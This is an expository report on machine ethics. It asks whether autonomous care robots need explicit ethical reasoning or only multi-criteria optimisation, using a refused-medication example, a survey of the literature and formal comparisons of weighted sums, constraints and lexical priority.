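# Whether autonomous machines need ethical reasoning or only multi-criteria optimisation

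## The claim and the terms it uses

Machine ethics studies how machines behave towards people, whereas the older field of computer ethics studies what people do with computers. Machine ethics has included from the start the claim that a machine acting unsupervised in an open setting, such as a home or hospital, must weigh ethical considerations, and that skill in pursuing goals is no substitute. The usual alternative is multi-criteria optimisation. A program measures each option on several criteria, such as time, battery charge and the risk of a fall. It then combines the criteria into a score, ranks them or sets limits on them, and chooses the option that does best.

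The debate began in the mid-2000s. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, proposed the research programme in 2004. Anderson, Anderson and colleagues (2021) recall in *Towards Moral Machines* that most people then took the idea for science fiction, so the Andersons' first aims were modest. They wanted to show that machines raise ethical concerns well before they are fully autonomous, that a program can represent and compute ethics, and that ethical principles can guide what a machine does. These aims did not require proving that optimisation fails. In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) used driverless trains and credit-card systems to argue that machines already make decisions which affect people's lives. They wrote that such machines must be able to assess whether their options are ethically acceptable, which involves more than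 product safety.

### The refused medication

This report uses one invented example throughout. A woman lives alone with a care robot that reminds her to take her medicines and brings them to her. She is mentally competent, meaning she understands her situation and can weigh it. One evening she refuses her heart medication. The robot can accept the refusal, ask her why and return in an hour, or notify a nurse.

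Accepting the refusal protects her authority over her own body and her peace in her own home. It may also harm her health, and how much depends on the drug and the doses she has already missed. Any mistake behind the refusal also goes undiscovered, such as a false belief that she took the pill at lunch.

Asking and returning keeps the dose available and gives her a chance to decide with better information. That chance matters in biomedical ethics, where a refusal counts as fully autonomous only if the patient understands what going without treatment will probably do and is not driven by pressure from others, pain, irrational fear or the effects of medication. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, similarly suggest that a home-support robot whose owner smokes might confirm that the owner knows the dangers and not intervene after that. In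 the medication case, this approach means an hour's delay and a second round of questions for someone who has already answered, and repeating those questions every evening would amount to pressure.

Notifying the nurse best protects the patient's health if the missed dose is dangerous, and it brings in someone who can examine her. But it also tells a third party something she may have wanted to keep private, may make her wary of the robot, and takes time the nurse could have spent on another patient.

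### Three claims in one

The claim that such a robot needs ethical reasoning contains three claims:

- Ethical decisions: some of the decisions that autonomous machines make are ethical decisions.
- Insufficiency: multi-criteria optimisation cannot settle those decisions properly.
- Machine reasoning: the machine itself must therefore reason ethically.

The "therefore" makes the claims look like a single argument, but one can accept the claim about ethical decisions without accepting that optimisation is insufficient, or accept both without accepting the conclusion.

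Slavkovik (2022), in *Automating Moral Reasoning*, offers a simple test for the ethical-decisions claim. Ordinary decision-making considers only the objectives, preferences and constraints of the agent that decides, while moral decision-making must also consider those of others. The robot's choice easily meets this test, since nearly all the interests at stake that evening are the woman's. However, the test does not specify how the decision should be made. Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism holds that the right action is the one with the greatest net good for everyone affected, and a program with the necessary information could find that action by multiplying and adding. A utilitarian can therefore accept that the robot faces an ethical decision and still hold that an optimiser could handle it. The founding argument also leaves room for this view. Allen and colleagues write that to minimise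 harm, a system must be cognizant of possible harmful consequences and select its actions accordingly, which an optimiser with a good measure of harm does.

Insufficiency needs an argument of its own, and Baum, Hermanns and Speith (2019), in *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability*, supply one. They imagine a hospital robot that serves up to three patients in separate rooms, spends energy in the corridors and has to recharge in time. Patients call it without transmitting how urgent the task is (they might otherwise always claim the highest priority), so the robot works from probabilities over tasks that range from fetching water to resuscitation. A standard planner gives every outcome ω a utility U(ω) and picks the option φ with the highest expected utility, given what the robot knows, θ:

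EU(φ | θ) = Σ P(ω | θ, φ) · U(ω)

The designers can set the value of a saved life above the penalty for an empty battery, so that the robot will drain its battery to save someone. But a robot beside a patient who needs resuscitation may have enough charge to do this and not enough to return to the charging station afterwards. If others will almost certainly need resuscitation later, the calculation can favour leaving to recharge instead of resuscitating the patient. Raising the value of a life does not help, because it raises the value of the later lives too.

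Baum and colleagues think that at least some ethicists would say the robot ought to save the patient in front of it, and that even those who disagree would hesitate to build a robot that leaves, since people who saw it go would not trust it. A defender of optimisation can reply that lost trust is one more bad outcome and belongs in the sum. Baum and colleagues concede that, on a consequentialist view (one that judges actions solely by their effects), adjusting the utilities might be all there is to machine ethics for a full-fledged moral agent. They reply that the robot is no such agent, that not everyone accepts consequentialism, and that people want hard guarantees and forbidden actions fixed in advance. These points count against a single adjustable score, but much less against multi-criteria optimisation in the wide sense, which already includes constraints (conditions an option must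 meet to be considered at all).

Another version of the insufficiency claim is about the form of the answer, not its content. Dennis and Fisher regard ethical reasoning as inherently multi-objective, because a machine sometimes has to choose between several ethical features. They still advise against using multi-objective optimisation to make the choice, arguing that it works against scrutability (people's ability to see how the system reached its decision) and verification. On this view, an optimiser could make the right choice about the medication every evening and still be unsuitable, because nobody could check why it made that choice.

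Even if optimisation fails in either way, the machine-reasoning claim needs a further premise about who should decide, because the machine is only one candidate. The robot could call the nurse after every refusal, or its designers could agree with the woman and her doctor, before the robot is delivered, which drugs she may skip without comment. Even Allen and colleagues, who consider artificial moral agents (machines that make moral decisions themselves) necessary and inevitable, want more human intervention in machines' decisions if the ability to build or manage such agents proves clearly limited. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, the philosopher James Moor writes that a robot may be competent to decide what someone should have for her next meal, but she may still justifiably prefer to decide for herself. He also thinks a robot might have distributed aid more fairly after Hurricane Katrina,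 when he judges the human relief effort to have been dangerously incompetent. In their 2011 collection, *Machine Ethics*, Anderson and Anderson likewise distinguish a machine that acts responsibly through its own ethical decision-making from ethics for the people who use machines, which leaves the users responsible for acting ethically.

### Autonomy, open contexts and ethical reasoning

"Autonomous" here describes how a system operates. Slavkovik contrasts autonomous systems with an iron, which needs continuous human control, a washing machine, which a person has to load and start, and a lift, which runs unsupervised but only makes pre-programmed choices in a fully controlled environment. An autonomous system works for long periods without oversight, processes signals from its surroundings and uses them to reason about what to do. Slavkovik lists ten degrees of autonomy, from a system that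 leaves every decision to a human to one that decides everything and can ignore human input. A care robot that proposes calling the nurse and waits for approval is near the middle of that scale, and one that makes the call and then reports it is higher. None of these systems is autonomous in the sense that the woman is, as a person entitled to run her own life.

An open context is a setting whose situations, people and relevant considerations the designers cannot list in advance. The woman's flat is open in this sense, unlike a lift shaft, because she may be fasting, a new prescription may have made her dizzy, or her daughter may have told her to stop the tablets. Allen and colleagues add that hundreds of engineers in different companies build the components of a complex system, and possibly nobody fully grasps how the whole will respond to new inputs. Dennis and Fisher (2024) write in *Specifying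 Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* that as environments become more dynamic and uncertain, it becomes harder to determine at design time what the ethics of a course of action would be, which creates the perceived need for machines that make ethical decisions at run time. But in 2009 Moor wrote that computers' lack of common sense was probably the most serious objection to robot ethics, because they worked best in well-defined domains. The need for ethical reasoning therefore looks greatest in open settings, where a machine is also most likely to reason badly, although large language models may have changed this since Moor wrote.

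Ethical reasoning in a machine means computation at the time of action that represents ethical considerations as such and uses them to choose or reject actions. A robot reasons ethically if it represents a person's refusal as a reason against insisting and the likely harm from that refusal as a reason for insisting, and chooses on that basis. A robot that only follows the instruction "after a refusal, wait sixty minutes and ask again" does not reason ethically, however considerate its behaviour. The definition does not exclude optimisation. A program that gives "respect for the person's refusal" a weight and adds it to the other weighted criteria might count as doing both, but the two sides disagree over whether a number with that label represents respect at all.

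A system can also meet the definition of ethical reasoning and follow its principle correctly, yet reach a disastrous result. Dennis and Fisher describe a smart home that they programmed with the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology that, among other things, forbids using a bad effect as the means to a good one. They gave people's safety a value of 10 and having the lights on a value of −1, because it uses electricity. In a simulation, a fire broke out after dark, and the people inside needed the lights on to see their way out. The system counted the lights as a bad effect used to achieve a good one, so it ruled the evacuation impermissible.

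The three claims concern only how the robot arrives at its choice, so they do not depend on whether it is conscious. Moor observes that a chess program lacks consciousness and still plays well, because it receives adequate information about the game and processes it well, and he sees no reason why ethics should be different. Allen and colleagues disagree among themselves on whether a computer could ever have a mind, but agree that one can study how to program acceptable behaviour regardless. Holding the robot morally responsible for a missed dose would plausibly require it to have intentions and free will, but the three claims do not address blame.

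### Moor's four classes and the idea of a prima facie duty

Much of the literature uses Moor's classification of machines. An ethical impact agent is any machine whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not, such as a fitness tracker that improves its wearer's health. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, typically for safety. Moor's example is the cash machine, which must pay out the right amount and often limits daily withdrawals. An example in care is a locked pill dispenser that releases only the prescribed dose at the prescribed hour. An explicit ethical agent can identify and process ethical information about a variety of situations and work out a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. The care robot would be one if it could work out whether the refusal or the missed dose should count for more on a given evening. A full ethical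 agent also has consciousness, intentionality (mental states that are about something) and free will. The nurse is an example. No existing care robot has these properties, and one that did would be a person.

Moor recommends aiming for explicit agents, since full agents are too ambitious a goal for now and implicit ones too modest. This is the machine-reasoning claim in his vocabulary. But Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, grants that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be only a matter of degree, and Slavkovik points out that one cannot tell the two apart without access to the machine's programming. She reports a refinement that asks whether the machine uses its own autonomy to make the moral choice. By that standard, a robot that recognises every refusal as ethically delicate and always passes it to the nurse is an implicit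 agent, however clever it is otherwise. Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, objects more radically that the "weaker" ethical agents are not agents at all. If so, the ethical-decisions claim needs rewording in terms of choices that people make through machines, though this would not change what happens to the woman that evening.

An explicit agent needs some account of how conflicting principles relate to each other, and machine ethicists have most readily borrowed the one given by the British philosopher W. D. Ross. For Ross, a prima facie duty holds unless a weightier duty overrides it in the case at hand. The duties to respect the woman's refusal, to prevent harm to her and to do her good all hold at once, and which prevails depends on the facts of the evening. In Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, by contrast, obedience always yields to the prevention of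 harm. In *Towards Moral Machines*, Susan Anderson rejects any such fixed hierarchy because it makes the top duty absolute, and Michael Anderson adds that even a robot's duty to maintain itself should sometimes override other duties and sometimes yield to them. The weakness of Ross's view is that it includes no procedure for deciding which duty is weightier. The Andersons later built systems to supply one.

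### The main camps

Advocates of explicit reasoning want the machine to represent ethical principles or reasons and decide by them. For example, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes a program that learns from rewards and has an extra module, which infers moral obligations from reasons and keeps the program's actions in line with them. Defenders of optimisation reply that ethical considerations are further criteria, which a well-designed score, ranking or limit can represent. A third camp holds that careful design for safety is enough and that talk of moral machines is misleading. This criticism is associated with Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins, and *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019) replies to it. Others would leave the ethical choice to a person and have the machine stop, ask or call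 for help. The newest camp expects ethical judgement to emerge from training on large amounts of human language and verdicts, without anyone writing the principles down.

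## Deciding whether a situation puts an ethical question to the machine

The camps disagree about how a machine should make ethical choices, which matters only if the machine has such choices to make. Many machines work around illness and danger without making any. A hospital lift takes people to operations that may save or kill them, but nobody thinks the lift should weigh their interests. Anyone judging a care robot must therefore determine whether the robot itself chooses between people's interests or only works where other people make those choices.

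### How an errand becomes a moral matter

On one view, nearly every autonomous robot can face ethical questions. Scheutz (2014), in *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures*, argues that any everyday decision can become morally charged, meaning that whatever the robot does, including nothing, could harm someone. For example, a robot fetching a glass of water may find a person lying in the hallway and have to decide whether to stop. Because nobody can tell beforehand which errands will turn out this way, he wants moral capabilities integrated deeply into the robot's control system. Scheutz (2017), in *The Case for Explicit Ethical Agents*, calls for moral competence in every cognitive system meant for human social settings, because a system that fails to meet people's normative expectations there risks causing harm.

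*Moral Rebel Agents* (2026) describes a simulation of such interrupted errands. Software agents with an assigned task come across victims they could rescue on the way, and norms forbid them to enter hazardous areas. When crossing a hazard took extra time, an agent that pursued only the task completed it at a rate of 0.726, while an agent bound by the prohibitions reached 0.813. The task-only agent took shorter routes through hazards and lost time there. The choice of route therefore raised no ethical question, since the forbidden route was also slower and a better route planner would have avoided it.

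The rescues are different, because stopping for a victim uses time that the assigned task needs. A utilitarian agent in the simulation rescued substantially more victims than the task-only agent, but it had the lowest completion rate of the five designs and broke the most norms. Another agent rescued victims only while it could still finish its task. So an errand can raise an ethical question after it has begun. But the researchers put the victims there, so the simulation doesn't show how often a robot carrying tea would encounter one.

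In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*, Susan and Michael Anderson maintain that autonomous machines' actions are ethically significant, though not necessarily matters of life and death. Misselhorn (2019), in *A Softwaremodule for an Ethical Elder Care Robot*, gives examples from daily care. One is how often, and how obtrusively, the system should check on a person at home who has not moved for a while. Someone afraid of lying undiscovered after a fall may welcome the interruptions, while someone who values her independence may find them annoying. Constantly monitoring a person's medical condition and reporting it to a hospital creates a similar conflict between health and privacy.

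Chen, Surendran and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Ethical Robotic Behavior in Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, studied two everyday tasks, sorting pills with an older adult and playing a game with a child. They asked lay people what they considered ethical, and asked ethics experts to apply formal frameworks such as utilitarianism and the ethics of care. When the person was performing badly, lay people and the experts applying most of the frameworks were wary of deceiving the older adult. Sorting pills carried the higher risk, because encouragement that is harmless in a game could leave someone with the wrong pills.

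These examples support the Andersons' point better than a rescue does. They also show that a mistake can do its harm gradually. A robot that offers medicine three times a day makes 1,095 offers in a year, and if it were slightly pushy when the woman refused, it would wear her down over months without any single event that someone would report as a failure.

### What designers cannot foresee

Scheutz's claim about what a robot may run into is related to an argument about what its designers can know. Allen, Wallach and Smit wrote that as systems become more sophisticated and work in more environments, having "ethical subroutines" of their own will become more important. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) reconstruct this argument from complexity in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*. In their version, engineers cannot program a response to every morally difficult case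 when both the robot and its surroundings are unpredictable, so the robot needs moral competence of its own.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins answer that this argument assumes someone will put unpredictable robots where their unpredictability can hurt people. The designers of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, may not know its next move, but its moves cannot injure anyone. They also find it inconsistent to call robots unpredictable while expecting the public to trust them. Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, reply that the only way to keep a driverless car as harmless as a Go program is not to use it, and that there are strong moral reasons to use it if it will save many lives. They think the same is true of care robots.

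The argument from complexity mixes two kinds of ignorance. Engineers may not know what their own program will do, in which case a moral component gives them one more program to worry about, and more testing or a simpler design looks like the better remedy. Or they may understand the program well but not know what the machine will encounter in the flat on a given evening. Only this second kind of ignorance supports giving the machine ethical competence of its own, and even then many unforeseen facts are ethically trivial, such as a new rug in the hallway that makes navigation harder.

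Alejandro Rosas, another contributor to *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*, thinks that a healthcare robot with a limited range of tasks can always do without explicit moral reasoning. Its programmers use ethical principles to write rules of the form "if the facts are p, do x", and the robot only has to establish the facts. He allows one likely exception, a robot that has to make a patient feel cared for in a sense close to love or friendship. For the refused medication, the rules could depend on the drug, the number of missed doses and what the woman said. Ten yes-or-no facts like these produce 1,024 combinations, which is manageable because most can share a rule. An eleventh fact that nobody thought of is harder to deal with. The complexity argument is therefore strong only where unlisted facts often change what the robot ought to do, not just how it should do it.

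### Being in the situation and having the role

Another objection is that robots will enter ethically difficult places but won't need ethical reasoning just because they are there. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins distinguish being in a morally charged situation from being delegated a moral role, which means being given the task of making the ethical choice. A therapy dog in a care home works among frail people whom it could hurt. Trainers make sure that it is safe and reliable, but nobody demands that it reason ethically. A heart monitor in an intensive-care ward is used where people make life-and-death decisions, but it makes none of them itself. Corti, an AI system that listens to emergency calls, relates the caller's breathing and speech patterns to the risk of a heart attack and shows the result to the operator, who decides what to do and is responsible for that decision.

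They use this distinction against the claim that moral machines are inevitable. Even if robots in hospitals and homes are inevitable, giving them moral roles is a separate decision that somebody has to make, and Corti is evidence that a machine can be useful without such a role. Machine ethics has nothing to add for robots without moral roles, just as it has nothing to add for the microwaves and coffee machines already in hospitals.

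This argument succeeds against the claim that explicit ethical agents are inevitable, and some defenders of machine ethics concede this. Alan Winfield does so in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*, and noted in 2019 that only a handful of laboratory prototypes existed. In the same paper, the Andersons say they meant that the need for machine ethics is inevitable, because autonomous machines whose actions matter ethically are already in development. They would still keep people in the loop where the ethics is disputed. Erica Neely argues there that a general-purpose system will meet some morally difficult situations simply because it does so many things, and that a person could not practically step in every time. Formosa and Ryan point out that even if such machines were inevitable, that would not be a reason in favour of them. A care home deciding about one robot can ask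 what role that robot will have without settling whether ethical machines are inevitable.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also argue that Scheutz's criterion is far too broad. Household devices can leak personal data, which can lead to blackmail, stalking or a refused mortgage. If potential harm is enough, and these harms count, then the television, the fridge, the alarm clock and the kettle all need ethical reasoning. Formosa and Ryan agree that a toaster should not be given ethical reasoning, but they also reject the opposite generalisation, that no machine capable of harm should reason morally.

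The charge is only partly fair to Scheutz, whose criterion applies to agents that can choose between actions, which an ordinary kettle cannot do. But the criterion also says that each option could *potentially* cause harm, and this is true of almost any machine that does choose. A robot vacuum cleaner that starts in the kitchen might trip the cook, and one that starts in the hall might trip a visitor. Nobody would call that a moral dilemma unless the robot had reason to think that one person's safety conflicted with another's.

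Fabio Fossa offers a narrower test in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*. If a task requires moral agency when a person does it, then delegating the whole task to an autonomous machine also delegates a moral role, even if no one intends it. Corti counts as a mere tool under this test because a person still completes the task, whereas a fully automatic emergency service would not. Fossa accepts that a machine could stop whenever a moral evaluation was needed, but thinks it would then lose much of its appeal as an autonomous machine.

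Fossa's test explains why delegation can happen unnoticed, but it treats the task as a whole. Night staff who look in on a resident notice whether she is breathing, and also whether she would rather they left. A sensor could take over the first check and leave the second to the staff. Formosa and Ryan give conditions for particular decisions. A machine may need moral reasoning if its inaction would allow harm, if it must weigh one person's safety against another's, or if safety conflicts with another value such as autonomy. In each case, they add that passing the judgement to a person must be impossible, too slow, too inefficient or otherwise inappropriate.

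### A monitor that can stay silent

The heart monitor, which seems the strongest of the critics' examples, supports their case less well once the monitor has to choose whether to alert someone. In the simplest version, doctors set a heart rate above which an alarm sounds. Choosing that limit involves a moral judgement, because a low limit wakes patients and tires nurses with false alarms, and a high one misses emergencies. The doctors have already made that judgement, and the monitor only compares the patient's heart rate with the limit.

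Now take a monitor in the woman's flat that estimates the probability p that she is having an emergency. Let M stand for how bad it would be to miss an emergency and F for how bad a needless alarm would be. Silence has an expected cost of p · M and an alarm has an expected cost of (1 − p) · F, so the monitor should raise the alarm when

p > F / (F + M)

If a missed emergency counts as 99 times worse than a false alarm, the monitor calls for help at any probability above 1 per cent. If it counts as nine times worse, the threshold is 10 per cent. When the monitor estimates a probability of 4 per cent one evening, the first setting sends an ambulance crew to the resident and the second lets her sleep. The sensors and the estimate are the same in both cases, so the outcomes differ only because the settings weigh her undisturbed night against her safety differently.

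Whether the monitor has a moral role depends on who or what sets F and M. If the manufacturer fixes them for every customer, the manufacturer has made the choice, perhaps badly. The woman and her doctor could instead set them for her alone. But if the software raises F on its own because she was distressed after the last false alarm, or lowers it because her daughter is away, the monitor is deciding how much her distress counts against the risk to her life. It then seems to be making an ethical decision, not just acting as a safety feature.

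This monitor also differs from Corti in what happens when it raises no alert. The emergency operator hears the caller whether or not Corti displays a warning, so a person always knows that there is something to decide. In the flat, nobody knows unless the monitor raises an alert. The nurse therefore decides only the cases that the monitor passes on, even though the manufacturer may say truthfully that a nurse makes every final decision.

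The distinction between situation and role still holds under this test, but it applies to individual decisions rather than whole devices. The same monitor can have no moral role by day, when a carer watches the same readings, and a considerable one at night. Even people who use the distinction can confuse it. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*, Adam Poulsen replies to van Wynsberghe and Robbins and describes the therapy dog as having been delegated a moral role, when they meant the opposite. Poulsen's own boundary is more practical. He argues that a care robot should reason ethically where it has to adapt its behaviour to one person's values, within predetermined situations, but that a surgical robot should not, because changing the plan on ethical grounds could injure the patient.

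### A camera, a glass of wine and two patients

Nallur, Dennis and colleagues discuss a telepresence robot in *A Partially Synthesized Position on the Automation of Machine Ethics*. The robot follows an elderly person around and carries two-way video and sound so that relatives or carers can be present remotely. In his part of the paper, Vivek Nallur describes a conflict between a carer who needs access to the patient and a patient who is in her bedroom and expects privacy. He sees conflicts between privacy and autonomy even in social settings, when she is talking with other elderly patients.

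If the carer switches the camera on by hand, the ethical choice is the carer's. The robot has a choice when it follows the woman to the bedroom door and its software determines whether the camera stays on. A designer could still settle most cases with a rule that the camera turns off at the door unless she agrees otherwise. That rule becomes a problem if she has been in the bedroom for three hours and does not answer. The carer is at the other end of the link and could decide in time, but the carer's wish for access is one side of the conflict. The woman is the better person to ask, and someone should ask her in advance in case she later cannot answer.

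Nallur also reports that, according to medical experts and caregivers, specific measurable features of a case determine which value takes precedence. If specialists can name these features in advance, programmers can write them into rules, so the camera example supports run-time moral reasoning less strongly than it first appears to. Nallur proposes that the machine draw on the stated preferences of those affected, which someone must already have collected.

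In van Wynsberghe and Robbins's wine case, an elderly person at home asks the robot for a fourth glass. They ask whether a robot that brings it is contributing to a poor choice about health, or is a good robot because it did what its user asked. They use the case to challenge the idea that moral machines could prevent their own misuse, since it is unclear what would count as misuse here. Formosa and Ryan ask what a relative should do. They say it depends on how drunk the person is, but that the relative should usually fetch the drink, because people do not normally override each other's choices for the sake of health.

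Uncertainty about the right answer suggests here that the robot does face an ethical question. But Formosa and Ryan's "usually" also describes a default that needs no moral reasoning, since a robot that always fetches the wine would do what they recommend on most evenings. The decision becomes the robot's only if somebody gives it the authority to refuse, and how serious a refusal is depends on the user. Someone who can walk to the kitchen loses a convenience, while someone who cannot is prevented from having the wine. The case also differs from the refused medication because the person asking has already had three glasses. Her ability to make the choice may have declined, and a default written for a sober adult does not account for that.

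Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also discuss a car whose breathalyser stops the engine from starting. A woman who has been drinking tries to escape a violent partner, and the car will not start. Formosa and Ryan doubt that such a device is better than one that could take her danger into account. The woman is harmed because the car has no discretion, but a system that can make an exception for her can also make one for a drunk driver who lies. Whoever decides how much discretion to allow is trading one group's safety against another's before any car leaves the factory.

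The third case comes from Veljko Dubljević, quoted in North Carolina State University's *Mathematical Formula Tackles Complex Moral Decision-Making in AI*. A care robot finds two people who need medical help. One is unconscious and needs urgent care, and the other needs it less urgently but demands that the robot treat him first. Dubljević asks which of them the robot should help first, and whether it should treat someone who cannot consent.

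Of the three cases, this one may leave the machine the least to decide. Ordinary triage puts the more urgent patient first, and a loud demand does not make a condition more urgent. Clinicians are also generally allowed to treat an unconscious person in an emergency when delay would be dangerous, unless they know of an earlier refusal. A designer who knows both conventions can program them. The machine then mostly has to settle questions of fact, such as whether the man is shouting because he is getting worse. It still faces an ethical question if the two patients are equally urgent and no convention ranks them, or if it finds a card on the unconscious patient refusing the treatment and cannot tell whether the card is still valid.

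The paper behind the announcement, by Michael Pflanzer, Dubljević and colleagues in the journal *AI and Ethics*, uses Dubljević's Agent, Deed and Consequence model rather than triage rules. In this model, people judge an action by the character and intention of the person performing it, the act itself and its results. The formula rates a proposed action from 1 to 5 on each component and calculates a weighted sum, using weights that a programmer or user chooses. Recognising an ethical question therefore does not rule out answering it by optimisation, although North Carolina State University presents the model as a correction to purely utilitarian programs. The model is also unproven in use. North Carolina State University (2025) gave simulations across a variety of scenarios and technologies as the next step, with real-world testing to follow only if the model passed.

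### Questions to ask about a particular machine

Four questions determine whether the machine faces an ethical choice or only works near one. They apply to each decision separately.

1. Does the machine have discretion? Silence, delay and a choice of whom to tell all count as options. If the machine only carries out a setting, the ethical choice belongs to whoever made the setting.
2. Whose interests conflict? They may belong to two people, or to one person whose safety is at odds with her privacy or her wishes. If one option is best for everybody in every respect, the machine has a planning problem.
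3. Can a person decide in time, and is it the right person? In a driverless car nobody may be quick enough, and Ben Byford cites research in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* suggesting that it may be too optimistic to expect passengers to stay alert. In a home there is often time, but whoever answers may have an interest in the outcome.
4. Did the designers know the relevant considerations? If they did, they could have settled the matter in advance, and the machine only has to recognise which case it is in.

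A machine faces an ethical choice of its own when it has discretion, interests conflict, no suitable person can decide in time, and its designers could not have listed in advance everything that matters. Few decisions fully meet all four conditions. When only the first two hold, the machine still takes part in an ethical decision, but someone else could make that decision instead.

The refused medication meets the first two, since the robot can choose what to do next and the woman's health conflicts with her wishes. On the third question, a nurse could decide about the dose by telephone if it can wait that long. But notifying the nurse is one of the disputed options, and a robot that asks her whether the refusal should stay private has already disclosed it. Only the woman is suited to decide that, and she can do so in advance, or that evening if the robot asks her.

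The fourth question divides the case further, because an agreement made in advance can settle which refusals the robot reports but cannot list every reason she may give. Suppose she has agreed that the robot will report a second missed dose, and on the second evening she says that the tablets make her dizzy and that she will ring the doctor herself in the morning. The robot has to choose between following the agreement and acting on what she has just told it.

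## Trying multi-criteria optimisation first

Engineers already have several methods that a robot could use to make such a choice. People who design aircraft wings or bus timetables constantly compare options that are better in one respect and worse in another. The best-known method is the weighted sum, which multiplies the score on each criterion by a fixed weight and adds the results. It is also the easiest to criticise, so a fair test of optimisation has to include the other methods too.

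### Scoring the refused medication

Suppose the missed dose is dangerous one evening, and we give the robot's three options invented scores from 0 to 10 on two criteria. Let f₁(a) be the score for how well option a protects the woman from harm, and f₂(a) the score for how well it respects her choice.

| Option | Protection from harm | Respect for her choice | Score with equal weights | Largest shortfall from 10 |
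|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notify the nurse | 10 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Accept the refusal | 0 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Ask and return | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |

One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. In symbols, a dominates b if

fᵢ(a) ≥ fᵢ(b) for every i, and fᵢ(a) > fᵢ(b) for at least one i

An option is Pareto-optimal if no other option dominates it. All three options in the table are Pareto-optimal, because switching from any of them to another lowers the score on one criterion. A fourth option, asking her every ten minutes until she gives in, might score (4, 1). The robot could discard it, since asking once and returning protects her just as well and respects her more. But the robot cannot use Pareto-optimality to choose between the other three.

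A weighted sum can. If w is the weight on protection, each option scores

S(a) = w · f₁(a) + (1 − w) · f₂(a), with 0 ≤ w ≤ 1

Notifying the nurse then scores 10w, accepting the refusal scores 10(1 − w), and asking and returning scores 4 at every weighting. At least one of the first two always scores 5 or more, so asking and returning never wins, although it is Pareto-optimal. A designer who thought it was the right thing to do could not get the robot to do it by adjusting the weight.

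The weighted sum even ranks asking her below tossing a coin to choose between notifying and accepting. The coin toss scores (5, 5) on average, which is better on both criteria than the (4, 4) for asking her. But on any given evening, the woman would get either a call to the nurse against her wishes or no protection.

Other optimisers do choose to ask. One way is to turn respect into a constraint by requiring a minimum score for it:

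maximise f₁(a), subject to f₂(a) ≥ 3

This rules out notifying the nurse. Of the two options left, asking and returning protects her better than accepting the refusal. Any minimum above 0 and up to 4 gives the same result, while a minimum above 4 leaves only accepting the refusal.

A designer can also compare each option with an ideal one that scores (10, 10), and minimise the largest shortfall:

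minimise max{10 − f₁(a), 10 − f₂(a)}

Notifying and accepting each fall 10 points short on one criterion, but asking and returning is never more than 6 points short, so it is chosen. The designer can still favour one criterion by multiplying its shortfall by w and the other's by 1 − w. Asking and returning is still chosen as long as w is between 0.375 and 0.625.

Lexical priority gives one criterion precedence and lets the other count only when options tie. With protection first, option a ranks above option b if

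f₁(a) > f₁(b), or f₁(a) = f₁(b) and f₂(a) > f₂(b)

The robot then notifies the nurse. If respect ranks first, it accepts the refusal. Neither ranking makes it ask and return, so lexical priority doesn't help a designer who wants a compromise.

In this example the fault lies in the weighted sum, not in optimisation. In a weighted sum, a point of protection always makes up for the same amount of lost respect, even when the woman would have no respect left. Someone who prefers to ask her probably thinks that the first few points on each criterion matter more than the last few. The robot can reflect this and still use a sum if it rescales the criteria first. If it adds the square roots of the two scores, notifying and accepting each get about 3.2 and asking gets 4.

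A defender of the plain weighted sum could also dispute the scores. If an hour's delay did little harm and asking politely imposed little, asking and returning might be scored (6, 6), and it would then have the highest weighted sum at any w between 0.4 and 0.6. The scores are judgements too, so an odd result may mean that someone scored the options badly.

### What a score can represent

The robot could make the same choices with many different formulas. Every ethical ranking of a finite list of options has a formula that captures it, provided the ranking is complete and transitive. A ranking is complete if, for any two options, one is at least as good as the other. It is transitive if, whenever a is at least as good as b and b is at least as good as c, a is at least as good as c.

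The proof scores each option by counting the options on the list, including itself, that it is at least as good as. If someone ranks asking first, notifying second and accepting last, the scores are 3, 2 and 1, and a program that maximises the score follows the ranking. This works however the person reached the ranking, whether by weighing Ross's duties against each other, consulting a priest or thinking about what a good nurse would do.

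The result can fail when criteria vary continuously. The economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that no numerical score can represent lexical priority over two continuous criteria. Suppose that protection and respect can each take any value from 0 to 10, that protection comes first, and that some score represents the ranking. At each level of protection, an option with respect 10 scores higher than one with respect 0, so there is a gap between the two scores. The gaps for different levels of protection cannot overlap, because every option with more protection scores higher than every option with less. Each gap therefore contains a fraction that lies in no other gap. But there are more levels of protection between 0 and 10 than there are fractions, so no such score exists.

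This matters less for a robot, because a computer stores only finitely many values. If both criteria take whole numbers from 0 to 10, the score 11 · f₁ + f₂ reproduces lexical priority exactly, since one point of protection adds 11 to the score and respect can change it by at most 10. So a weighted sum can act as a strict priority if the weights are unequal enough. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) similarly note in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* that suitable weights can reproduce a system's vetoes.

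A more practical problem with lexical priority is that finely measured criteria almost never tie. If the robot estimates the risk of harm to six decimal places, her refusal will hardly ever count, because one option will nearly always be slightly safer. Designers can fix this by sorting risks into bands and treating those in the same band as equal. The width of the bands then determines how much extra risk the robot will accept to respect her refusal.

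These results mean that if a robot's ethical verdicts on an evening form a complete and transitive ranking, some optimiser gives the same verdicts, so a critic cannot claim that ethical reasoning would choose an action no optimiser could. The critic can still argue that the ranking is incomplete because some values may be incomparable, or object, as Dennis and Fisher do, that an optimiser's choices are hard to check.

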